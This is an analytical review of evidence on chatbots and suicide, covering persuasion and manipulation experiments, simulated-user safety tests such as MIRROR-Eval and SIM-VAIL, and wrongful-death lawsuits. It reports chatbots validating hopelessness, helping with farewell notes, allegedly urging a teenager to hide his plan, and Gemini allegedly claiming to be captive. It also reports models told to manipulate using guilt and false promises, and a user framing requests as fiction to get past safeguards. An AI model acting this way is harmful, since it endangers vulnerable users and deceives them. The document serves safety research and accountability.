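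These effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted the volunteers again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

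### Manipulative tactics and their results

Hackenburg's team asked its models for information, so we can learn little about manipulation from its experiments. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. About two-thirds of them then discussed the matter with Gemini 3 Pro, which pursued a hidden goal with or without instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest read cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation relative to that of one-sided reading.

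A model judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. Yet neither version was measurably more effective on policy, and both changed more minds than the cards did.

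Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since participants whose conversations contained them were less likely to change their beliefs. Participants who read attacks on another group were more likely to change theirs. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. A model might also use guilt mainly with people who are already resisting persuasion, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

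The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. On supplements, participants who talked to the version with no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than those who read the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's health safeguards made it stiff and repetitive, and that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they were written as reviews. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in most comparisons. Because the effect varied this much between a fund and a sleep supplement, neither result is a good basis for estimating the effect on suicide. Akbulut and colleagues leave mental health and companionship to future work.

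Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model that complied with almost everything in the APE retest, found that it was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it manipulated more effectively. Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to settle whether it did. The odds that a participant would change belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margin of error was wide enough that the increase could have been due to chance.

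### From opinions and donations to suicide

These findings give decent support, at least for some models, to the claims that AI is more persuasive than experts and that some models will argue for nearly anything. It doesn't follow that a model could talk a person into suicide. The models that argued for terrible things were addressing a program, and the humans who changed their minds were discussing policies, funds and charity. The comparison with experts also matters less here than in politics, because for a person in despair the relevant comparison is with having had no such conversation, or with having talked to a friend.

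It is hard to predict from an average shift in opinion how many people will act if people act only above some threshold. Suppose a persuader moves everyone by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and people act only above 90. A person who starts at 10 ends at 23 and does not act, but a person who starts at 80 ends at 93 and does. Suicidal feeling is not a single number, but the example shows how the same persuasive skill could be harmless to nearly every volunteer and dangerous to a few people whom no experiment includes. The example also assumes that everyone moves equally far, which nobody has shown for people in crisis.

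Besides most people's strong will to live, there are other reasons to expect AI persuasion to have a smaller effect on suicide than on policy views or donations. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing. The AI's advantage over humans came from making many checkable claims, and a person's attachment to their children doesn't depend on such claims. Hackenburg's team also cites earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, so success in changing opinions may not predict success in changing actions.

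On the other hand, someone in crisis may already be leaning toward suicide and be too exhausted to argue back. They may also have talked to the same chatbot every night for months, whereas the volunteers spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an existing relationship can make messages unusually effective, and they did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The fading of the effect is also less reassuring here, because even a brief change of mind could lead to suicide, which can't be reversed.

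In the donation experiment, volunteers rated the AI above the canvassers on every persuasive technique in the questionnaire, and the largest gap was in getting them to plan how they would act. This is concerning because clinicians treat the step from thinking about suicide to planning it as decisive. But the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, and planning a donation is very different from planning suicide, so the finding is little more than a reason to study whether AI can move people toward such plans.

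These experiments don't support strong conclusions beyond the people studied. A compliant model could plausibly make things worse for someone already close to suicide, but the experiments give little reason to think it could bring a person who is well to that point.

### Evidence that could narrow the gap

A direct experiment would randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide or to one that doesn't. No ethics committee could approve it. The researchers would be trying to cause a death, the participants would gain nothing, and people in crisis are less able to give valid consent to such a risk. Even if the trial stopped at the first sign of harm, that might be too late. Trying only to make participants slightly more hopeless would still be unsafe, because nobody could be sure the effect would stay slight.

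Willingness is much easier to study. Researchers could add statements about suicide to APE, simulate a listener who already partly agrees, and have clinicians check a sample of the judge's ratings. This would put no human listener at risk and would cost little. Inspect Evals ran all 600 topics on three models, for one round each, for about $16.

Researchers could test whether distress makes people easier to persuade by repeating a harmless experiment, such as the one on donations, with volunteers who have also filled in a questionnaire about their mood. Hackenburg's team examined 14 characteristics of its volunteers, some of them psychological, and found that only prior attitude and prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed how much more persuasive the AI was than humans. But this comparison could miss a characteristic that makes people easier to persuade, because the AI's lead would stay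 the same if the AI and humans both became more persuasive by the same amount.

Trials could also test whether a chatbot can persuade distressed people to do something helpful. Under clinical supervision, it could encourage them to ring a friend or keep an appointment, and researchers could count how many do. This would be the most direct evidence available of how much a conversation can influence someone in distress. The results might not apply to harmful persuasion, since a person who partly wants help may be easier to move toward it than away from it. A trial lasting several weeks would also show whether the effect grows with repeated conversations, which none of the experiments on policy or donations has tested.

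## Tests with simulated suicidal users

In these tests, a simulated user expresses despair, and researchers check whether the chatbot's replies ease it, overlook it or make it worse. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, nobody tells the chatbot to do harm. Most of the evidence on drift comes from tests like these, though some simulated users also make direct requests.

### How the method works

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, describe their test, MIRROR-Eval, in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Most of the team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and one member is at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. The test goes like this:

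1. The researchers write six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each profile sets out the person's history, way of talking and typical reactions. The team drew on a Singaporean study of people who had died by suicide and on a checklist of ten warning signs. Every persona has an ideation version, in which the person thinks about dying but has no plan, and a planning version, in which the person has settled on a means or a time.
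2. A language model plays the persona. Google's Gemma 3 27B receives the profile as its standing instructions, reads the whole conversation so far and writes the next message.
3. The chatbot under test replies through the same public interface that ordinary users see. The two continue for 20 turns, each turn being one message and one reply. In pilot runs of 10 to 30 turns, most conversations had stopped developing by about turn 15.
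4. A model judge, GPT-5.4, reads the transcript alongside a written rubric. It rates how much risk each user message reveals and whether each reply recognises that risk. It then looks for nine harmful behaviours, which earn red marks, and seven protective ones, which earn green marks. Agreeing that the user's life is hopeless earns a red mark, for example, and urging the user to talk to family earns a green one.
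5. Human experts check part of the process. Which part they check varies from study to study, and it makes a great difference to how far the scores can be trusted.

Testing a companion app through its public interface has the advantage of including the instructions and design choices that its maker adds on top of the model. Much of the app's behaviour comes from these, and a test that sends messages straight to the model misses them.

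### Results for eight chatbots

Liao and colleagues tested four general-purpose chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. Replika offers a single companion, while Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them. The team tested three Character.AI characters (Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader) and counted each as a separate system, which made eight systems in total. Each system had ten conversations with each of six personas at each of two stages, or 120 conversations per system and 960 overall.

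| System | Conversations with five or more red marks | Average red marks per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | about 15 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | about 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

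The Bully Cheerleader was designed to be adversarial, so its bad score is not surprising. The other two Character.AI characters scored about as badly, which suggests that the choice of character wasn't the main problem.

A user with a plan gives the chatbot a much clearer warning than one who only says that life is pointless, so a system with working safeguards should do better at the planning stage. The share of conversations with five or more red marks fell from 23.3 per cent at ideation to 10.0 per cent at planning for GPT-5.5, and from 43 to 28 per cent for Gemini, but rose from 65 to 100 per cent for Grok. The average number of red marks rose from 6.0 to 18.0 for Replika and from 10.6 to 21.2 for Best Friend. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, at least one reply glorified or normalised suicide, helped with a plan or supplied harmful information.

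Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may detect explicit content more easily, or that the simulated user may behave differently once it has a plan. Easier detection could explain some of the rise, but not why GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved.

Many of the bad replies came from chatbots that had recognised the risk. The judge counted a conversation as fully recognising the risk if the chatbot did so in at least 60 per cent of the turns where risk was present and never missed a turn with explicit planning. Grok met this standard in 85.0 per cent of its conversations, yet 82.5 per cent of them contained five or more red marks. Across the general-purpose chatbots, recognising the risk was only weakly correlated with having fewer harmful conversations (−0.165).

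### When one reply earns both marks

The rubric marks each behaviour in a reply separately, so one reply can earn both red and green marks. In one conversation with the 13-year-old persona, Grok listed two crisis lines, which fits the rubric's definition of a protective act. In the same reply, it told her that she was allowed to wish she could vanish, which earned a red mark for validating a harmful belief. Both crisis lines were American, although the team had written the persona for Singapore.

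Liao and colleagues count a conversation as red if any reply in it earns a red mark, whatever else the chatbot does. This is sensible for the gravest behaviours, since a user may act on the harmful part of a reply and ignore the rest. If green marks cancelled red ones, a chatbot could make up for almost any harmful reply by adding a helpline number. But the rule makes the overall verdict very strict. If each of 20 replies independently had a 3 per cent chance of a red mark, 46 per cent of conversations would count as red. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one red mark in 48.3 and 46.7 per cent of their conversations, which looks much worse than the figures in the table. Unlike in the example, though, their red marks were clustered. Claude's red conversations had about three red marks each on average, and more than half of its conversations had none.

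A green verdict means only that the judge found nothing harmful. The rubric doesn't give a red mark for merely failing to suggest professional help, so a chatbot could offer bland sympathy for 20 turns and pass.

A chatbot's warmth was a poor guide to its safety. At the ideation stage, companion apps averaged 6.83 green marks per conversation for listening without judgement, about 60 per cent of the average for general-purpose chatbots. But they directed the user to crisis help in only 5.4 per cent of those conversations, compared with 82.9 per cent for general-purpose chatbots.

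### Weak points in MIRROR-Eval's scoring

OpenAI makes both the judge, GPT-5.4, and one of the chatbots it judged, GPT-5.5. A judge may favour replies that resemble its own, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge could introduce this kind of bias. Claude Sonnet 5 still had fewer red marks than GPT-5.5, and only an enormous bias could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the companion apps. A smaller bias could affect closer comparisons, such as the one at the planning stage, where the judge rated GPT-5.5 as fully recognising the risk in every conversation and Claude as doing so in only 76.7 per cent.

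A bigger problem is that the six experts reviewed only the rubric's definitions, which they mostly agreed with. They didn't score transcripts, so the study gives no estimate of how often a clinician would have given the same marks as GPT-5.4. Of the five experts the paper names, only one has a clinical job title, although mental-health practitioners separately reviewed the personas and prompts.

Two of the six experts rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", and the team then revised the rubric. Red marks for this behaviour increased more than any others in companion apps between the two stages, from 2.02 to 5.77 per conversation, and made up about 30 per cent of the apps' red marks at the planning stage. The companion apps would still score badly without these marks, but the exact size of the increase depends on a behaviour that the experts found hard to define.

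The figures for displacing human connection are odd too. A chatbot receives this red mark when it presents itself as better than real relationships or disparages the user's real supporters. At ideation, GPT-5.5 received it 2.50 times per conversation, slightly more often than Character.AI's Best Friend, at 2.42. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell whether GPT-5.5 really does this as often as a character designed to be a friend, or whether the judge gave the mark too readily.

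The order of the two safest systems is also uncertain. Claude had five or more red marks in 12 of its 120 conversations and GPT-5.5 in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies update these products without announcing it, so the results describe the chatbots only as they were between May and July 2026.

### Less encouragement, but help with writing

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported on a much larger set of simulations. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours related to mental health, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. The simulations covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

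Transluce found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks related to suicide, including creative writing, farewell notes and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting this distress and go on helping. Increasingly, a single reply both suggested support and supplied what the user had asked for. This is an improvement, since older models were more likely to produce the harmful material without expressing concern. MIRROR-Eval found the same mixture of harmful and supportive behavior.

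GPT-4o had roughly the opposite weakness in the tests of persuasion on violent crimes, where it refused every request for help with the act but often agreed to argue for it. A suicidal user's request for a poem or a letter looks ordinary, and the only sign of danger may be something the user said ten messages earlier. Refusing all writing about suicide would be a poor solution because novelists and bereaved relatives have good reasons to write about it, so the model has to assess the user as well as the request.

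Transluce did more than most to make its simulated users realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce then adjusted the simulated users to match. The drawback is that this gave two of the companies being tested some influence over the test.

Mpathic, a company in Seattle, found a similar pattern when it ran its clinician-led tests of high-risk conversations on six leading models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to direct prompts about suicide, but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

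### Older and newer models

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same companies. Its framework, SIM-VAIL, defines 30 types of user by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as permission to do something risky. Each type had three conversations with each of nine models, 810 in all, and a model judge scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk.

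The name refers to a loop in which a reply that seems kind worsens the user's condition. In one of the team's examples, a depressed user expresses hopelessness, and the chatbot says that withdrawing from people is understandable. The user feels understood and withdraws further, which the chatbot also validates. The same reply might not harm someone who has just had a bad week. Depressed users got especially worrying replies when they described their suffering as meaningful or admirable and wanted the chatbot to agree.

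Newer models were safer overall, except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst score of the nine models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best. Models sometimes improved on one kind of risk but got worse on another, so an average score can hide a new problem.

SIM-VAIL's scores were checked in more ways than MIRROR-Eval's. Judges built on models from two companies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.9, although both could make the same mistake. A psychiatrist on the team also assembled conversations of known high and low risk, and the judge separated them almost perfectly, but these were probably easy cases. The version published in Nature Medicine in August, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), added a validation study with clinicians as annotators.

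Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found an even sharper improvement at OpenAI. The researchers, from the City University of New York and King's College London, invented a user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. They tested five models and coded 200 results by hand. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. When Lee raised suicide, Grok agreed and argued for it. Gemini described Lee's family as a threat to Lee's bond with the chatbot. GPT-5.2 declined to write the family a letter presenting the delusion as fact, and offered to help write one saying that Lee was frightened and needed support.

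Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were also recent models, so a later release date evidently isn't enough to make a model safe. Nicholls told 404 Media that some companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, had put real effort into reducing these harms, and that their progress shows that reducing them is technically feasible. The study used only one invented user and five models, so it can't show how general the differences are. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study's script for adapting to the models' replies, which gave the researchers less control over what each model received.

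The least encouraging results on newer models come from the test that uses real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They split the transcripts into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and replayed them, giving each model 589 different conversation histories. At each user message, the model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the model's reply never changed what the user said.

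Every model they tested was better than the original chatbots at avoiding replies that were delusional or sycophantic, built a relationship with the user, or helped with harm. But later and larger models were not consistently better than earlier and smaller ones from the same company. Even GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, did much better in the replay than in the transcripts. The team expected this because it had picked conversations that went unusually badly, and a second attempt at such a conversation tends to go better. The replay may also leave out things that influenced the original chatbot, such as its memory of other conversations. So the improvement over the transcripts is weak evidence of progress, and the test may understate how often such replies occur in real products.

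Together, these results are good evidence that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic openly encourage suicide much less often than models of GPT-4o's generation did. The evidence for progress on subtler kinds of agreement is weaker.

### Long conversations

Families often describe months of conversation with a chatbot before a suicide, while most safety tests last a few minutes. After a hundred turns, a conversation may contain dozens of the model's own agreeable replies, which makes it harder for safety training to prevent another.

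In SIM-VAIL, the risk score rose as conversations went on, quickly for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, and the model playing the user could end one sooner if it had provoked a clear violation. This early stopping is part of the reason the last turn was sometimes the worst.

Nicholls and colleagues tested models in much longer conversations, at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. GPT-4o got worse, describing itself as an algorithm at the start and claiming to be an emerging mind by the end. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious over the conversation, and Claude eventually told Lee, the simulated user, to step away and call someone. Because Lee's beliefs became steadily more extreme, the longer conversations contained more evidence that something was wrong, which can help a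 model that treats what the user has said as a warning.

Moore and colleagues found that a more recent model, GPT-5.4, gave more delusional replies and was less likely to discourage violence when it received more of the earlier conversation. When the team placed 350 additional messages before the conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. These results may differ from Lee's because the histories come from people whose chatbots had encouraged them, so a longer history contains more encouragement for the model to continue. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team found that length had an effect beyond that of the chatbot's accumulated replies.

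Part of the decline may come from models failing to notice the danger. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 49 models and eight clinicians could identify suicidal thinking in 400 statements, some of them suicidal, inserted at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. It scored them by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged statements that are suicidal and R is the share of suicidal statements that are flagged. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and 200 turns in. Models in every family, including newer and larger ones, did worse when the statements came later in the conversation.

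Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns, so a model that starts with high accuracy may decline and still be better at detection than a professional. The content of the earlier conversation mattered as well as its length. Repeating the task instructions restored most of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts, which suggests the models had in some sense lost track of the task. Detection is also the easier half of the problem, as Grok's results in MIRROR-Eval show.

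A good score over 10 or 20 turns is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will treat someone who has talked to it every night for months. Few tests cover such long-term use. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer by giving its simulated users 30 sessions before a crisis. In one version, the user never mentions the crisis again, and the researchers check whether the chatbot accepts an unsupported claim of recovery.

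### What a simulated user cannot show

Each message from a simulated user is a language model's prediction of what such a person would write. A real person might ring a friend, say that he feels better when he doesn't, or close the app, whereas MIRROR-Eval's personas stay for all 20 turns. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SimAI* that existing simulators overlook how psychological states affect one another. For example, anxiety can make someone avoid talking about a problem, which leaves them more isolated and so more anxious. The team trained a simulator on networks of such links derived from 516 psychotherapy cases. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees then interviewed simulated patients and, on average, rated this simulator's patients as more authentic than those from competing simulators.

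A simulated patient who seems authentic to a clinician in an interview may not react to a chatbot as a real patient would at home. The cases also describe people who had reached a therapist, which many people in crisis never do. Li and colleagues also found that older simulators produced less varied people when they started repeatedly from the same short profile. If that is also true of MIRROR-Eval's simulator, we learn less from its ten conversations per persona than we would from conversations with ten different people.

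Simulations also can't show how often these conversations happen. Every conversation in MIRROR-Eval contains a crisis because the researchers wrote one into it. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot in a week and that it responds badly in 10 per cent of crises. There would be 10,000 bad conversations a week if 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis, but only 100 if 1 in 100,000 is. A simulation can estimate only the 10 per cent, and even that figure may not hold for real users. *Remembering Is Not Enough* uses fixed probabilities for the different courses a crisis could take, and warns readers not to treat them as estimates of how common those courses are. The frequency of crises has to be measured from records of real use, such as OpenAI's count of users who express suicidal intent or an audit of more than 20,000 conversations with a mental-health app.

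A failed test also doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, because a person may shrug off an appalling reply or take a careful one as a rejection. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the prompts and scoring criteria for *DistressBench* (2026), which explicitly warns that it doesn't measure real-world harm and that a high score doesn't make a model fit for use as a mental-health product. Moore and colleagues come closest to studying real harm, since their 18 participants reported suffering it. But none of those people received the new replies, so the replay can't show whether a different model would have left any of them better off.

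## Deaths, lawsuits and usage data

The people in court cases are real, but lawsuits are a selective kind of evidence. A family sues after a death, its lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the company replies with others. No jury has yet decided any of the main suicide cases, so most of what follows is allegation. (Anyone in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

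### Chai and Character.AI

In March 2023, the widow of a Belgian man in his thirties said publicly that he had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, the default chatbot on the companion app Chai. She gave journalists the chat logs. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and by her account the chatbot encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Eliza ran on a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model far weaker than today's, so producing such replies evidently doesn't require an advanced model. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company added a supportive text beneath conversations on unsafe topics. In August 2023, campaigners complained to two Belgian authorities about age checks, transparency and personal data, but not about the cause of the man's death. Belgian authorities opened an investigation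 of Chai in 2024.

The first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company was filed in October 2024, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that brought the suit. In a wrongful-death suit, relatives ask a civil court to hold somebody responsible for a death. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His parents' lawyers allege that the characters sent him romantic messages and urged him to stay loyal, and that no meaningful safeguard activated when he mentioned suicide. Screenshots described in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* show a character asking him directly, much as a counsellor would, whether he had been considering suicide. After he answered, its reply appeared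 to normalise the idea.

Character Technologies, the company that runs the app, argued that the US Constitution protects its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 the judge let much of the case go ahead, writing that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. Garcia's lawyers describe the ruling less cautiously, writing that she concluded the output was not speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. They agreed in principle in January 2026, and the agreement also covered four related suits, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). The terms are confidential and the defendants admitted nothing, so the best-known early case produced no finding about what caused the death.

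### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, using the logs of his chats with GPT-4o as evidence.

The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to think positively until January 2025, when it began giving him information about suicide methods. They say it told him that his family didn't understand him as it did, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and helped him draft a farewell note. They also say that when he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan so that somebody would stop him, the chatbot urged him to keep it hidden. If the chat log confirms this, it is the most important exchange in the case, because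 it shows that Adam wanted to be stopped and that the chatbot's next reply discouraged him from letting his family know.

The parents also allege that OpenAI told the model to assume that users had good intentions, and removed a rule that had ended conversations about suicide. They say that the company's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), lists claims of wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

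OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributes the harm, to the extent that it can be said to have a cause, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It says he broke its terms of use and got past warnings by claiming to be building a character for a story. It also says that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, that he got detailed information from another AI platform and a website, and that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

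The misuse argument seems a weak explanation of what went wrong, even if a court accepts it. Presenting a request as fiction is one of the most common ways around a model's rules, and it's predictable that some unhappy teenagers will talk to a chatbot about suicide. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A clause in the terms of use may limit the company's liability, but it wouldn't protect a 16-year-old in crisis, who is unlikely to have read it.

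The 100 referrals are harder to assess. They show that ChatGPT often recognised the danger, and they would be strong evidence in OpenAI's favour if the replies around them were also safe. But if the parents' account is accurate, ChatGPT offered help and undermined it in the same months, much as Grok did with the simulated 13-year-old in Singapore.

Adam's history is the strongest part of the defence. It makes his survival without ChatGPT less certain, and anything he learned elsewhere reduces how much ChatGPT's information added. But it doesn't rebut the allegation that ChatGPT advised him to hide his plan, and such advice is more dangerous to someone who is already suicidal. OpenAI also asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial and everyone who had supervised him over five years. The family's lawyer called this "despicable", but the request follows from the defence,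 since a company that blames other causes has to find evidence of them.

The unusually flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot be the explanation, because it came out 13 days after Adam died. Any sycophancy he encountered came from the earlier version. The case is still pending in San Francisco.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. He died by suicide on 2 October, and his father sued Google the following March. In CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the family's lawyers say his exchanges with Gemini became something like a romance within days and ended with Gemini presenting death as the way for the two to be together.

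Their allegations go further than those in the other cases. They say that Gemini claimed to be a conscious being in captivity and gave Gavalas missions to free it. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes a mission for which he armed himself and drove more than 90 minutes to a site near Miami International Airport. He was to intercept a truck and stage an accident that would leave no witnesses, but no truck came. When he asked whether he was in a very realistic role-playing game, Gemini allegedly dismissed the doubt. The lawyers blame Google's design, which they say kept Gemini in character and encouraged emotional dependence.

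Google replied that its models generally do well in such conversations but aren't perfect, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Google doesn't deny that the conversations took place. The suit was before a federal court in California in May 2026, and no ruling on its merits has been reported since.

### Gordon, Carrier and Habib

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2025, and his mother sued OpenAI two months later. He had told ChatGPT about his struggles with mental health. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, she alleges that the chatbot persuaded him that living was the wrong choice, described the end of life as peaceful, and turned a favourite childhood book into a lullaby about suicide. OpenAI called the death very tragic and said it was reviewing the filings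 and had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people toward support. If the quoted messages are representative, the harm came more from the chatbot's arguments and imagery than from any information it gave him.

In Carrier v. OpenAI, a Canadian mother makes a similar claim about her 24-year-old daughter, who died in 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that she filed the suit in a California state court on 11 June 2026. Neither her case nor Gordon's has led to a reported ruling.

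Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT occasionally, for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, they allege, it steered him toward nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, though it had access to his age. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. They say OpenAI alerted nobody in the 23 days between that question and his death, and that on the last night ChatGPT helped him schedule a post to appear after his death.

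The family says that Lebanese police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, and named long exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussion as a contributing factor. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to a known earlier illness, as it does in Adam Raine's case. But teenagers often hide distress from their families, so the lack of a known history is only moderate evidence that he was well. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This is even weaker evidence, because both words refer to living well and any long discussion of ancient ethics would use them often. The replies to his question on 30 March would be much more useful to a court.

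### The coordinated cases and the states

In February 2026 a Californian court ordered that 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine, proceed together. Lawyers had described eight of them in the motion for that order, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of those five families also allege deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide, a crime in California. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, including Habib's, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs are living people who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic, so the number of suits is not a count of deaths.

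Much in these lawsuits depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. The families say that design choices such as emotional intimacy are defects. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Lawyers disagree about what the Garcia ruling decided on this question. National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot in that case as a product for claims about its design, while Mondaq reports that she left the question open.

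Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit. They accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, and Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the allegations include coaching people to kill themselves. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. An OpenAI spokesman quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) said that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. These suits may get further than the families' because a state can often win a consumer-protection case by proving that a company misled the public, without having to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

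### Requests, drift and hidden aims in the cases

Some of the allegations involve requests that a chatbot should have refused. Adam Raine allegedly asked for information and for help with a note, and Mathias Habib allegedly asked for help scheduling a post. In Transluce's simulations, newer models still helped with tasks like the note and the post.

In every case, conversations that began with schoolwork, travel plans or a question about Stoicism drifted over weeks or months to the subject of death. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT led Habib into Stoicism "unprompted". But he had raised Marcus Aurelius, and either a tutor or a program trained to continue a conversation would move on to related philosophers. Drift can therefore explain the whole path, including the parts he never asked for, without the system having a direction of its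 own.

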